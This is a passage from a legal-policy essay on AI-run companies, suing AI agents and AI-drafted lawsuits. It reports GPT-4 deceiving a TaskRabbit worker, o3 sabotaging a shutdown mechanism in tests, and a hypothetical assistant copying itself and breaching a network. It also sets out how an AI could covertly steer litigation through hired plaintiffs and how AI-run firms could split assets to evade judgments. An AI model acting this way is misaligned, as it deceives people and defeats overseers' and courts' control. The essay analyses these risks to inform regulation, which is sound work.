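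A separate part of the draft covers decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), companies that run wholly or partly on a "protocol", a set of technical and governance rules usually written in software. Each DAO needs at least one human legal representative to act for it wherever the law requires a human, which would presumably include starting a lawsuit. But the representative is liable only for damage caused by deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or a breach of the law, the company's constitution or its instructions. A representative who signed an ordinary weak claim because the protocol required it would therefore be fairly safe. The draft also requires a human promoter to set the company up, with unlimited liability for the costs of formation, but it releases the promoter from those obligations once the company is registered.

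Two of the draft's provisions are stricter. One bans hidden partners and people who lend their names to a company, and makes them liable without limit if the company and others cannot pay. The other requires a DAO to keep a record tying each share to an identified holder, or lose its registration. But inspectors would need a court order to examine parts of the protocol that are trade secrets, and those parts might show who makes the decisions.

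The government sent the bill to Congress in May and has since softened it. On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a responsible party, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). She spoke of "human" control, but also said that the responsible party could be a legal person with suitable expertise. Unless the final wording rules this out, one automated company might supervise another. By 29 August the bill had not reached a vote and the government was still negotiating changes to win support, according to Beraza's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* (2026). A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad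 Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and includes rules on identifying their real owners.

### Delaware's company with one human

Delaware, where a large share of American corporations are registered, is considering a more cautious experiment. In summer 2026 a state committee proposed a new entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) explains that an AIC could sign contracts, own property and be sued within a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial under relaxed rules. An entity that can hold contracts can normally enforce them, so an AIC could probably have sued for the missing data in its own name.

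Cawley (2026), in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*, reported on 1 November that the plan needs only one human. That person would be a real check on litigation if they had to approve each lawsuit, but not if they only had to be available to answer the regulator's questions.

The AIC is still a proposal. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that on 26 October James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about it. Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reports that on 19 November the state was still considering the law, and that transparency remained a large open question.

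### People hired or persuaded to sue

An AI agent can already hire people. RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, lets agents book people for errands in the physical world, and those people need not know who is employing them. In a 2023 safety test described in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model, with some help from researchers, got a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, telling the worker that it had poor eyesight. No lawsuit is known to have begun this way, but a hired person could easily sign a complaint and take it to a courthouse.

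The main obstacle is that the person needs a claim. A stranger hired for $50 lost nothing when the seller kept the start-up's money, so the stranger has no standing. An AI system using hired plaintiffs to attack a company would have to find people the company had wronged, or put people in a position to be wronged. The second method has precedents in disability and housing cases, where "testers" look for violations with a lawsuit in mind. In 1982 the US Supreme Court let a housing tester sue even though she had no intention of renting a home. Some of these suits do a lot of good, and an AI system that recruited testers would be hard to tell apart from a diligent campaign group.

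Once the case begins, the human plaintiff legally controls it. The plaintiff can drop the case or settle for less than the AI system's target, and the system has no contract it could enforce in its own name to prevent this. The other side can question the plaintiff under oath about what happened to them and who suggested suing, and the court may order the plaintiff to pay costs. A hired plaintiff who learns of these burdens may well quit.

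In practice, control of a case depends on who understands it. A self-represented litigant who cannot follow the papers will tend to file whatever the AI system sends and rely on its advice about settlement offers. If the litigant is paid only while the case continues, they have an even stronger incentive to obey. Having a lawyer would weaken the AI system's control, because American ethics rules require lawyers to follow the client's decisions on settlement and to resist interference from whoever pays the bill.

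### Claims assigned to a friendly owner

Many legal claims are property that the owner can transfer. The start-up could assign its $90,000 claim to another company, which would then sue in its own name. In *Sprint Communications v. APCC Services* (2008), the Supreme Court allowed this even where the new owner had promised to hand back all the proceeds. The data agent has nothing to assign, but it could persuade the founder and hundreds of other disappointed customers to transfer their claims to a company that follows the agent's instructions.

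Courts have some defences against sham transfers. In *Kramer v. Caribbean Mills* (1969), a Panamanian company assigned its claim to a Texas lawyer for $1, and the lawyer promised to pay back 95 percent of any net recovery. The Supreme Court held that this was a collusive attempt to get into federal court. Several states also restrict champerty, which is roughly buying a stake in someone else's lawsuit. New York forbids buying certain claims for the purpose of suing on them, but exempts purchases of at least $500,000. Its highest court held in 2016 that a buyer must actually pay that sum to qualify.

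These rules cover sales at a false price and sales arranged to get a case into federal court. They would not cover a genuine sale to a company that is unusual only because software runs it. *Kramer* also would not stop the new owner from suing in state court, and some states have abandoned champerty.

### What a licensed lawyer adds

Companies cannot represent themselves in US federal courts. The usual authority is *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), in which a council of prisoners asked for a waiver of court fees. The Supreme Court held that only natural persons qualify for the waiver and, in explaining why, restated the old rule that a corporation may appear only through licensed counsel. Lower courts apply the rule to LLCs, including those with one member. A federal appeals court held in 1983 that a company cannot avoid the rule by assigning its claims to someone who argues them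 without a lawyer.

If an AI-run company wants to sue in federal court, a human lawyer whose licence is at stake must agree to file the case. This is the strongest safeguard now in force, but it has gaps. Many small-claims courts let an employee speak for a company, and the rule does not apply to individuals suing for themselves. It also does not require the lawyer to meet anyone from the company. A company normally instructs its lawyer through a manager, and a lawyer who receives prompt, sensible emails from "the manager" may never learn that no human wrote them. In 2023 the American Bar Association changed its model ethics rules to require lawyers to look into the circumstances of each representation, but the change was meant to catch crime and fraud, and an AI-run company with a good contract claim is committing neither. If the lawyer files the AI system's drafts unread, the only remaining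 safeguard is the lawyer's duties as signatory.

Rules against unauthorised practice forbid people without a licence from doing legal work for others. They can stop a human stand-in from appearing for an AI-run company, and they have stopped at least one experiment with AI. In 2023 Joshua Browder, founder of the legal-services company DoNotPay, planned to have a defendant in traffic court repeat what an AI system said through an earpiece. He dropped the plan after, by his account, state bar officials threatened him with prosecution. Browder had advertised his plan, whereas a plaintiff who quietly repeats advice from a phone looks like anyone else exercising the right to argue their own case.

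### Finding out who is behind the plaintiff

Federal Rule 7.1 requires a corporation to name its parent and any listed company that owns 10 percent or more of its stock. When federal jurisdiction depends on the parties' citizenship, an LLC must also identify its members. Some courts also require parties to disclose outside funding. Since 2021, the federal court in New Jersey has required them to identify certain funders and state whether a funder must approve settlements. An AI system is neither an owner nor a funder, so a plaintiff could make all of these disclosures truthfully without mentioning that one was involved in the case.

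Company records may not identify a company's owners. According to WyoFile, agents in Wyoming can register thousands of LLCs without knowing who owns them, as long as they have contact information. A 2026 bill, the Wyoming Legislature's *SF0082*, would have required agents to keep owners' names and addresses, but WyoFile reported that it failed in the state's House of Representatives. The bill also exempted DAOs, whose owners may be the hardest to trace. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a new federal duty to report their owners.

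The best evidence on stand-ins comes from patent cases that did not involve AI control. In 2022 Colm Connolly, chief judge of the federal trial court in Delaware, became suspicious of several small LLCs that were suing over patents and ordered their owners to testify. One owner ran a food truck and knew little about the patents. A business called Mavexar had recruited the owners by promising them a share of the proceeds, and had been giving the lawyers their instructions. Connolly referred lawyers to disciplinary authorities in 2023. When the owner of another LLC refused to appear in person, he fined her $200 a day, and an appeals court upheld the fine in 2024.

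The story would be almost the same with an AI system in Mavexar's place. A judge uncovered the arrangement by asking the nominal owners simple questions, after the paperwork had failed to reveal it and the lawyers had gone along with it. This method requires a judge who is already suspicious and has days to spend on the matter, and most courts will not have one.

### Requiring a natural person in control

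The obvious response is to require a natural person to control every entity that litigates. This would go further than Ohio's bill, which restricts who can hold office in a company. It would also address the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, about corporations "suing you in court, and there is no human behind". Caravello adds that when people run a company, someone can lose a job or a bonus over a lawsuit, whereas an AI-run company might shut down one agent and start another.

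Courts need a definition of control that they can test, and a workable one is that a named human can start, settle and end the case, knows enough to use those powers, and loses nothing by overruling the AI system. The last condition matters because an operating agreement could let a manager settle but require the dismissal of any manager who does so against the software's advice.

A court could first require a short certificate naming the controlling human and whoever instructs the lawyer. The lawyer would confirm having spoken to that person directly. This would be enough for most cases and would take an ordinary small business a few minutes. The judge could examine some plaintiffs more closely, such as a new company with no employees that has filed forty suits, along with a random sample of the others. In these cases, the controlling human would attend in person, without a phone or earpiece,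 and explain what the dispute is about and what settlement would be acceptable. If the answers were poor, the judge could ask for the operating agreement and payment records. Conversations with the lawyer would mostly stay privileged, but the identity of whoever gives the instructions usually isn't privileged.

If a plaintiff fails because no human is in charge of the case, dismissing it immediately would be too harsh. The claim may still be valid, as in the data dispute, where the seller did keep $90,000. The court could instead pause the case to give a human time to take charge. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 17(a) already works this way when someone sues on a claim that belongs to another person.

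The rule would catch owners who are absent or don't understand their case, but not an attentive owner who understands the case and agrees with the AI system every time. It probably shouldn't catch that owner. Clients have always followed good advice, and a poor plaintiff who finally has some should not have to prove that they think independently. A very persuasive system could therefore still direct a great deal of litigation through willing humans. The rule would at least ensure that a person the court can question and punish has the power to stop each case.

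## Suing an AI system

Suppose the start-up in the data dispute learns that it dealt with an AI sales agent, which took its $90,000 and promised data that did not exist. The start-up can't sue the agent, because the agent is not a legal person. It can sue the company that deployed the agent, and perhaps the developer of the underlying model. This is usually better than suing the software would be, because companies can hold money to pay damages.

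### The people behind the system

A defendant gains little by blaming its software. In 2024 Air Canada faced a claim in a British Columbia tribunal over its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts that the airline in effect called the chatbot a separate legal entity, an argument the tribunal described as "remarkable" and rejected. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was more at fault.

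*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes attributing an AI system's conduct to identifiable human principals throughout the law. It argues that courts need not ask whether the software has a mind, because they already infer and impute intent when that is useful.

A plaintiff may be unable to identify the principal. Srinivasan (2026) points out that an agent often divides a request among agents from other companies, while the liability rules now being written assume a single agent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone asking an assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in a rival company's model and some cheap open-source agents, and one of these systems gets into a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody admits to running the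 one that approved the connection.

A known owner may also have done nothing wrong. Lemley and Casey (2019) note in *Remedies for Robots* that this can defeat a claim, because much of the law of damages depends on fault. Legislators can fix this without allowing suits against AI systems themselves. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and requires claimants to prove a defect but not carelessness. The directive would not help the start-up, because its loss is purely financial.

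### Which thing is the defendant

If the law allowed a suit against the sales agent, the plaintiff would have to identify the defendant, and there are at least four candidates. The model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, are the most durable, but thousands of unrelated customers may use the same weights, and a judgment against them could hurt all those customers. The running copy that made the promise is the most precise choice, but it may have existed for only ten minutes. The account it used is easy to name, but several agents can share an account and one agent can use many. The agent together with its memory and instructions is probably closest to what the start-up thinks it dealt with, but its operator can copy that memory, edit it or attach it to another company's model.

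Arbel and colleagues distinguish between thin and thick identification. Thin identification links an AI system's act to a human who may be held responsible for it, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that misbehaved.

The example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrates thick identification. If people always blame Anna for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not restrain Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, the court has to treat them as a single defendant. Otherwise Anna will confess to everything and give her money to Betty. Copies of an AI agent could resemble the twins in either case, and nobody can yet tell which by examining the model's weights.

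A plaintiff may be unable to show which of several identical copies of an AI agent caused the harm. A Brazilian court faced a similar problem when a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins had fathered a child, and it ordered both to pay support. Holding every copy of an agent liable would make sense if the copies worked for the same owner, but it would be unfair to owners whose copies did no wrong.

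### Serving the papers and getting an answer

Michalski (2018), in *How to Sue a Robot*, finds no clear way to serve a summons on a robot. Delivery is fairly easy. In 2022 a New York court let a crypto company serve unknown hackers by sending a token, with a link to the court papers, to their digital wallet. But the copy of an agent that opens the message may have no authority to respond. Developers also train agents to resist prompt injection, in which someone places text in a document to make an AI system that reads it follow their instructions. An email from a stranger ordering the agent to appear in court closely resembles prompt injection.

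If the agent does not answer in time, normally within 21 days in federal court, the start-up can seek a default judgment, which is worth only as much as the start-up can collect. If the agent answers, a statute would have to specify whether it can represent itself, as an individual can, or needs a lawyer, as a company does.

The court also needs power over the defendant. Michalski imagines a foreign firm whose driverless truck injures a man in New Jersey. A human driver could create the deliberate contact with the state that jurisdiction requires, but the truck is property and has no intentions, so Michalski concludes that the man could not sue the firm there. This probably overstates the problem, because a firm that sends its own trucks on deliveries to New Jersey has chosen to do business there, whether or not a person is driving.

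Somebody could copy or delete the agent before the case ends. When a human party dies, a court can substitute the estate, and Delaware keeps a dissolved corporation open to suit for three years. The natural counterpart for an agent would be a rule that a judgment binds any copy that takes over its memory or its assets. The agent's stored state may also be the best record of why it made the promise. The developer or cloud host usually controls that record, so the order to preserve it has to go to them.

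### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would be easier to name in a lawsuit than an AI agent. An A-corp can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and a public registry lists its owners. Each A-corp has a cryptographic key, and an act counts as the company's only if it carries a valid signature. The AI manager that holds the key can issue limited tokens to other systems, so that one copy can only read network settings while another can spend up to $100.

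In the data dispute, the start-up's software could have checked the sales agent's token against the registry before paying. When the data failed to arrive, the start-up could have identified the defendant from the signature. The A-corp could not have argued that a rogue copy exceeded its instructions, because the copies would have no legal existence of their own.

This would achieve thin identification for every agent that uses the system. The claim about thick identification is more ambitious. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so the manager should share control only with systems whose goals match its own. A-corps whose managers choose badly will waste their assets and fail. Each survivor should behave like one consistent agent that damages can deter, without anyone having to look inside the model. This is plausible for companies that trade for years, but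 less convincing for a company set up to commit one fraud, since its failure afterwards may be part of the plan.

Arbel and colleagues accept that fraudsters will not register their AI agents voluntarily. They want the law eventually to require agents that act in public to be registered, and to make businesses check those agents' credentials. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), they object that without registries, keys and ownership disclosure, the liability provision in Argentina's original bill on automated companies "cannot find its defendant".

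### What a judgment could do

Damages compensate the victim if the defendant has assets. They deter an AI agent only if it learns of the risk and needs those assets to reach its goals. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. But a model that reacts to a penalty in a simulation may not react to a distant and uncertain one in the middle of a long task. Michalski warns of a "Faustian bargain", in which treating robots like the separate parties that the law already recognizes makes the law easier to enforce but reduces what claimants recover.

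An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. It does not compensate anyone for past harm, and courts enforce it by punishing disobedience as contempt. Lemley and Casey expect that it will be difficult to order a robot to refrain from something, and harder to order it to act. A human salesperson would understand an order to stop promising data the company does not have, but for an AI agent, a developer would have to turn that order into training or filters and test whether they worked. A judge will usually do better to order the deployer to fix or withdraw the agent.

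*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) describes law-following AI, a proposal under which developers would build agents that refuse to take illegal actions for the people they serve. The law places duties on persons, so AI agents currently have no legal duties to follow. A legislature could give agents duties without rights, or developers could train them to act as if a human's duties applied to them. Such an agent should obey an injunction even if the threat of contempt would not deter it. The approach depends on the training working and on the agent recognising forged court orders, and it offers no remedy to a victim whom the agent has already harmed.

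Suspending an AI agent disables it while preserving the evidence, and puts pressure on an owner who loses income each day it is suspended. Deletion is worse for the claimant because it destroys evidence and possibly the defendant's only valuable asset, and other copies may keep running.

Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research that suggest how an agent might react to a threat of deletion. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when it was instructed to let "the machine", instead of "yourself", be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt described them as the only copy. A threat of deletion may therefore affect an agent's behaviour, but the agent could learn to evade the court instead of obeying the law.

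Courts and regulators can already disable AI systems by giving orders to companies. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Alexander and Simon write that a state can dissolve an AI-run company it has created. Dissolution removes the company's legal powers, but the software may keep running.

### A million-dollar risk in a hundred pieces

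An owner can arrange for an AI-run company to have very little to lose. For example, a business might run 100 AI agents, each of which could cause a $10,000 loss. If one company owns all the agents and holds $100,000, it can pay the victim of a single accident in full. If the owner instead puts each agent in its own company with $1,000, the total set aside is still $100,000, but the victim of any one agent can collect only $1,000 and has to bear the other $9,000.

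The split also gives the owner less reason to spend money on safety. Suppose each agent has a 5 percent chance per year of causing a $10,000 loss, and a $200 safety inspection would remove that risk. The inspection prevents an expected loss of $500, which the single company would nearly always have to pay, so it buys the inspection. A company with only $1,000 to lose would save an expected $50, so it would not buy one.

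*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an economic analysis by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Zucca argues that minimum capital requirements for each entity become ineffective because AI entities cost almost nothing to create.

Business owners were splitting their assets among companies to limit liability before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that underfunding the companies did not by itself make him personally liable. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to stop AI systems from multiplying A-corps, and note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with customers. Zucca's point weakens this comparison, since software could do the paperwork for a thousand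 small companies at little extra cost.

Splitting also helps an owner hide money. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a scenario from Hoel and Aguirre in which thousands of AI-run companies registered in the Marshall Islands challenge each enforcement action in court and move their assets to sister companies. Creditors can ask a court to reverse transfers made to cheat them, but they have to find the money first. US federal courts generally cannot freeze a defendant's assets before judgment in an ordinary damages claim.

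If all 100 agents share a model, one defect can make them fail together. The victims would then lose $1 million and could collect only $100,000, whether the owner has one company or a hundred. Zucca compares the developer to a lender that packages its loans and sells the risk to others, except that the victims never had a chance to price the risk they bear. Rules on such sales require the seller to keep at least 5 percent of the risk, which here would be $45,000 of the $900,000 that the victims cannot collect. Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of the $900,000, and the whole $1 million if nobody can observe how carefully the developer worked.

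Insurance regulation commonly requires enough capital to survive a year with 99.5 percent probability. A shared defect with a 1-in-300 chance of appearing each year falls outside that requirement, so there is almost no reward for preventing it. Zucca would combine liability across companies under common control and require developers to hold capital against defects in their models. The result is theoretical, and a court applying it would need proof that the model, not the deployer's instructions, caused the harm. Full liability might also end the free release of model weights, because developers cannot supervise or charge the people who download them.

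### Tools that need no AI personhood

Lawmakers could use registration, registered agents, bonds, suits against property and compulsory insurance without making any AI system a legal person, just as they require number plates on cars without giving cars rights. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre want a national registry with similar identifiers that tie each AI agent to a human supervisor. They have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to be the responsible human.

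An American company must generally name a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts court papers for it. A statute could require the same of anyone who deploys an AI agent in a state. If foreign deployers ignored the rule, the state could treat them as having appointed a state official to accept papers for them. Massachusetts did this with out-of-state drivers for accidents there, and the US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1927. A similar law for AI deployers would settle most of Michalski's truck case, but it would not provide money to pay damages.

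A bond is money or a guarantee that the owner provides in advance. If every company in the earlier example posted a $1,000 bond, the victim would be only slightly better off, so the bond has to reflect the risk of everything the owner controls. Full cover would cost small firms too much, so a legislature would probably require less.

A suit against property, like the one against the casks of wine, is called an action in rem, and it helps when the owner is missing. A court can arrest a ship, and the owner usually posts security to get it back. Since 1999, US law has let trademark owners sue a domain name if they cannot find or reach its owner. The start-up could sue the sales agent's digital wallet or prepaid computing credit if a statute allowed it and the court could seize them. Weights are a poor target because seizing one copy leaves the others running. The claimant can recover no more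 than the property is worth.

Compulsory insurance probably helps victims the most. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. One bad update to a widely used system could still produce thousands of claims in a day, so insurers would need large reserves or government backing.

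British motor insurers jointly fund a body that compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A levy on AI developers could similarly fund compensation for the victims of AI agents that are uninsured or whose operators cannot be traced. The start-up might then recover part of its $90,000 even if nobody discovered who ran the sales agent. But a fund that covered financial losses as well as injuries would attract invented claims, which AI makes easy to write.

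## Cheap filings and the capacity of courts

The start-up in the data dispute needs a lawyer to sue in federal court because it is a company, but an individual who lost money in the same way could sue without one. Now that AI has made complaints cheap to write, courts may receive many more such cases without gaining any judges, and people with good claims may have to wait longer. The number of people suing without a lawyer has risen sharply since 2023. AI is probably one cause, but nobody has measured how much of the rise it explains.

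### Twice as many plaintiffs without lawyers

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases filed in US federal courts since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For most of that time, about 11 percent of cases involved a self-represented litigant. The share was still 11.4 percent in the 2023 fiscal year, then rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. The annual number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 to 41,490.

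Nearly all of the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, whose cases roughly doubled. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer became slightly less common. The rise was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the early work is writing a clear account of what happened. Patent and securities cases hardly changed. In all but six states, filings exceeded their highest annual total before AI. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that filings in Vermont, an outlier, jumped from about 45 a year to over 1,100, nearly all of them immigration petitions. Shah and Levy attribute the jump to one group of litigants choosing a favourable court, and their national results hold without Vermont.

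They also examined 46 million docket entries, which record each filing or order in a case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. The increase reflects both more cases and a 38 percent rise in entries per case, from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries in cases with lawyers also rose, by 23 percent, so self-represented litigants account for only part of the added load.

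Measuring how these cases end is harder, because any recent case that has already finished must have been a quick one. Shah and Levy therefore included only cases filed at least 180 days earlier, and counted only what happened in each case's first 180 days. On this measure, cases ended as quickly as before the pandemic. Judges dismissed 63 percent of those that ended, compared with 60 percent before AI. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent, clear losses fell from 19 to 13 percent, and clear wins stayed below 1 percent. If easier drafting had mostly attracted hopeless claims, dismissals should have risen more. But we can learn little from this method about cases that both sides fight for years.

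### Other explanations for the rise

Everyone with an internet connection got ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no group of Americans without it whose lawsuits could serve as a comparison. Anything else that changed after 2022 could have produced the same curve. Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect, but they argue that the share had been stable for so long that the break is difficult to explain without AI.

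Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Household debt was growing, which left more people unable to afford a lawyer. Federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of ordinary people pulled back in 2025, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions. The paper also notes that filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and that the self-represented share had already risen from 10 to 14 percent between 2008 and 2012.

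Debt is a weak explanation because it mainly makes people defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell, although debtors do sometimes sue their lenders. The retreat of federal enforcement may have contributed to the jump in 2025, but it came too late to explain the increase in 2024. Filings recovered after the pandemic, but the self-represented share stayed flat until the end of the 2023 fiscal year. The rise after 2008 is the most serious objection because it suggests that hard times alone can move the share by several points, though the recent rise was faster, at more than five points in two years.

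The concentration in simple cases doesn't settle the matter either. Shah and Levy read it as a sign of AI, because chatbots help most where drafting is most of the work. Georgetown Law replies that people with consumer and foreclosure disputes are also poorer than people with patent disputes. Looking for signs of AI use in the complaints themselves is a better test.

### Why one detector flagged 10 percent or 98 percent

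Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged rose to 1 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. The sample includes lawyers' complaints, and it probably contains too few from self-represented litigants because lawyers, journalists and researchers supply most of the documents in the archive it came from.

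The AI detector Pangram was chosen because *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) had found that it almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. Georgetown Law objects that this benchmark contained no legal text, that detectors have wrongly flagged people writing in a second language, and that paraphrasing can hide AI text. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 800 old complaints, which is a good answer to the worry about false accusations but does not show how many AI-written complaints it missed.

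Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes *Detection Objection*, a November 2026 paper in which researchers ran an AI detector on complaints filed that year in Santa Clara County, California. The detector flagged between 10 and 98 percent of the complaints, depending on its settings.

A detector typically gives each text a score, and somebody has to choose the cutoff above which a text counts as AI-written. Legal writing uses a narrow vocabulary and a lot of standard wording, which leaves fewer differences for the detector to measure. Human and AI complaints are therefore likely to get similar scores, so a small change in the cutoff would reclassify many of them. The detector's makers may also have set the cutoff using other kinds of writing. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found this problem in Kazakh, where one detector was good at ranking AI passages above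 human ones, but its default cutoff still flagged 7.6 percent of the human passages.

The Stanford team needed court filings of known origin to calibrate its method, ScoreMix. It used nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found invented citations, a fairly reliable sign that AI was involved, as examples of AI writing, and filings from before ChatGPT as examples of human writing. ScoreMix estimates what share of new filings resemble the AI examples more than the human ones.

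The simplest version of this calibration needs only a little arithmetic. In an invented example, a strict cutoff flags 5 percent of the old human filings and 80 percent of the known AI filings, while a loose cutoff flags 60 percent and 100 percent. In a new batch, the strict cutoff flags 35 percent and the loose one flags 76 percent. Although these two figures are far apart, both imply that 40 percent of the new batch are AI filings, since (35 − 5)/(80 − 5) and (76 − 60)/(100 − 60) both equal 0.4.

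After calibration, the researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara complaints, excluding debt collection cases, up from almost none in 2022. According to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026), the share among self-represented litigants in the county rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026, and about a third of lawyers' complaints also showed signs of AI. The true share could be higher, because the calibration's examples of AI writing come from people careless enough to cite nonexistent cases, and it may miss chatbot drafts that litigants edited carefully.

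State courts handle nearly all American cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), so they matter most here. Law360 Pulse's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that their civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes. That increase is weak evidence of a surge in AI-written filings. Pangram flagged only 1 percent of federal complaints in 2023 as AI-written, and even if it missed most AI-written complaints, few people seem to have been using chatbots to draft lawsuits that early.

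Courts also can't tell from an estimate for a whole batch which complaints AI wrote. In the invented example, humans wrote about one in twelve of the filings flagged by the strict cutoff. Even so, lawyers are already using detectors against individuals. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026) reports that US Justice Department lawyers gave a Texas court Pangram results to support their complaint of "defense by ChatGPT". Some of the defence filings had already disclosed AI use, so the detector added little. Nor does an argument become worse because software wrote it. Courts would do better to use detection for planning and to judge each filing by its contents.

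### Access to drafting

AI may help people write complaints without helping them win. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (July 2026) found nearly the same rise as Shah and Levy, from 11.33 to 16.94 percent of about 2.8 million federal cases. Both studies rely on the same federal database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Cohen-Sasson adds a comparison of outcomes between complaints that look AI-written and complaints that do not.

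Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 self-represented complaints on three features more common in AI prose: sentences of similar length, certain words, and a more varied vocabulary. Complaints that scored above a threshold were flagged as AI. Some complaints from before ChatGPT were also flagged, so the paper reports the increase in the flagged share over that baseline. The increase was 13.9 percentage points for free-form complaints and 4.3 points for those on a court's standard form, which leaves less room for AI prose.

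The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.01 citations per thousand words against 4.40 for the others, but they did worse. Judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of unflagged complaints, and 47.8 percent ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39 percent. Too few cases reached final judgment to show a difference in win rates. Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI may be helping people draft complaints without helping them obtain a remedy.

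The comparison probably exaggerates the disadvantage. It covers only cases that have ended, and flagged complaints are more common in recent years. If a recent case has already ended, a judge probably dismissed it quickly, whoever wrote the complaint. People with weak claims may also be more likely to use a chatbot because no lawyer will take their case. The data give no sign that AI helps plaintiffs win, but they do not show that it makes them lose.

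Self-represented people often describe their problem in everyday terms or start from a popular misconception about the law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may accept the misconception and build on it, so polished writing may not help. For example, a tenant who wrongly believes that a landlord's rudeness is illegal could receive a fluent complaint about rudeness.

Even so, Judge Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, and many of her colleagues find cases easier to rule on when AI has helped write the papers, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* adds that she often understands AI-assisted arguments better than those that litigants wrote alone, though some contain errors. This is compatible with the higher dismissal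 rate, because a judge can reject a bad claim sooner when the claim is clear.

Many more people can also get settlements while the success rate stays the same. Shah and Levy counted roughly 390 settlements per quarter within the first 180 days of self-represented cases before AI, and more than 900 by mid-2025. If AI caused much of that increase, hundreds of people each quarter are getting settlements they would not otherwise have got. Some defendants may have settled only to avoid legal fees, but a safeguard that simply returned filings to their old level would also prevent the settlements that were deserved.

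### Delay in a court near its limit

Delay depends on how close the number of new cases is to the number that judges can finish. The simplest model of a queue shows how. Suppose a court can finish μ cases a week and receives λ a week on average. A new case finds L cases in the court on average, and each takes 1/μ weeks, so the new case spends T = (L + 1)/μ weeks there, including its own turn. If λ cases arrive each week and each stays for T weeks, then L = λT. Putting the two together gives

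T = 1/(μ − λ).

The average time a case spends in the system is therefore one divided by the court's spare capacity. If a court can finish 100 cases a week and receives 90, its spare capacity is 10 cases a week, and a case spends an average of 0.1 weeks in the system. If filings rise by 10 percent, to 99 a week, the average time rises tenfold, to 1 week, and the average number of cases in the court rises from 9 to 99. At 101 filings a week, neither average is stable, and the backlog grows by about one case a week.

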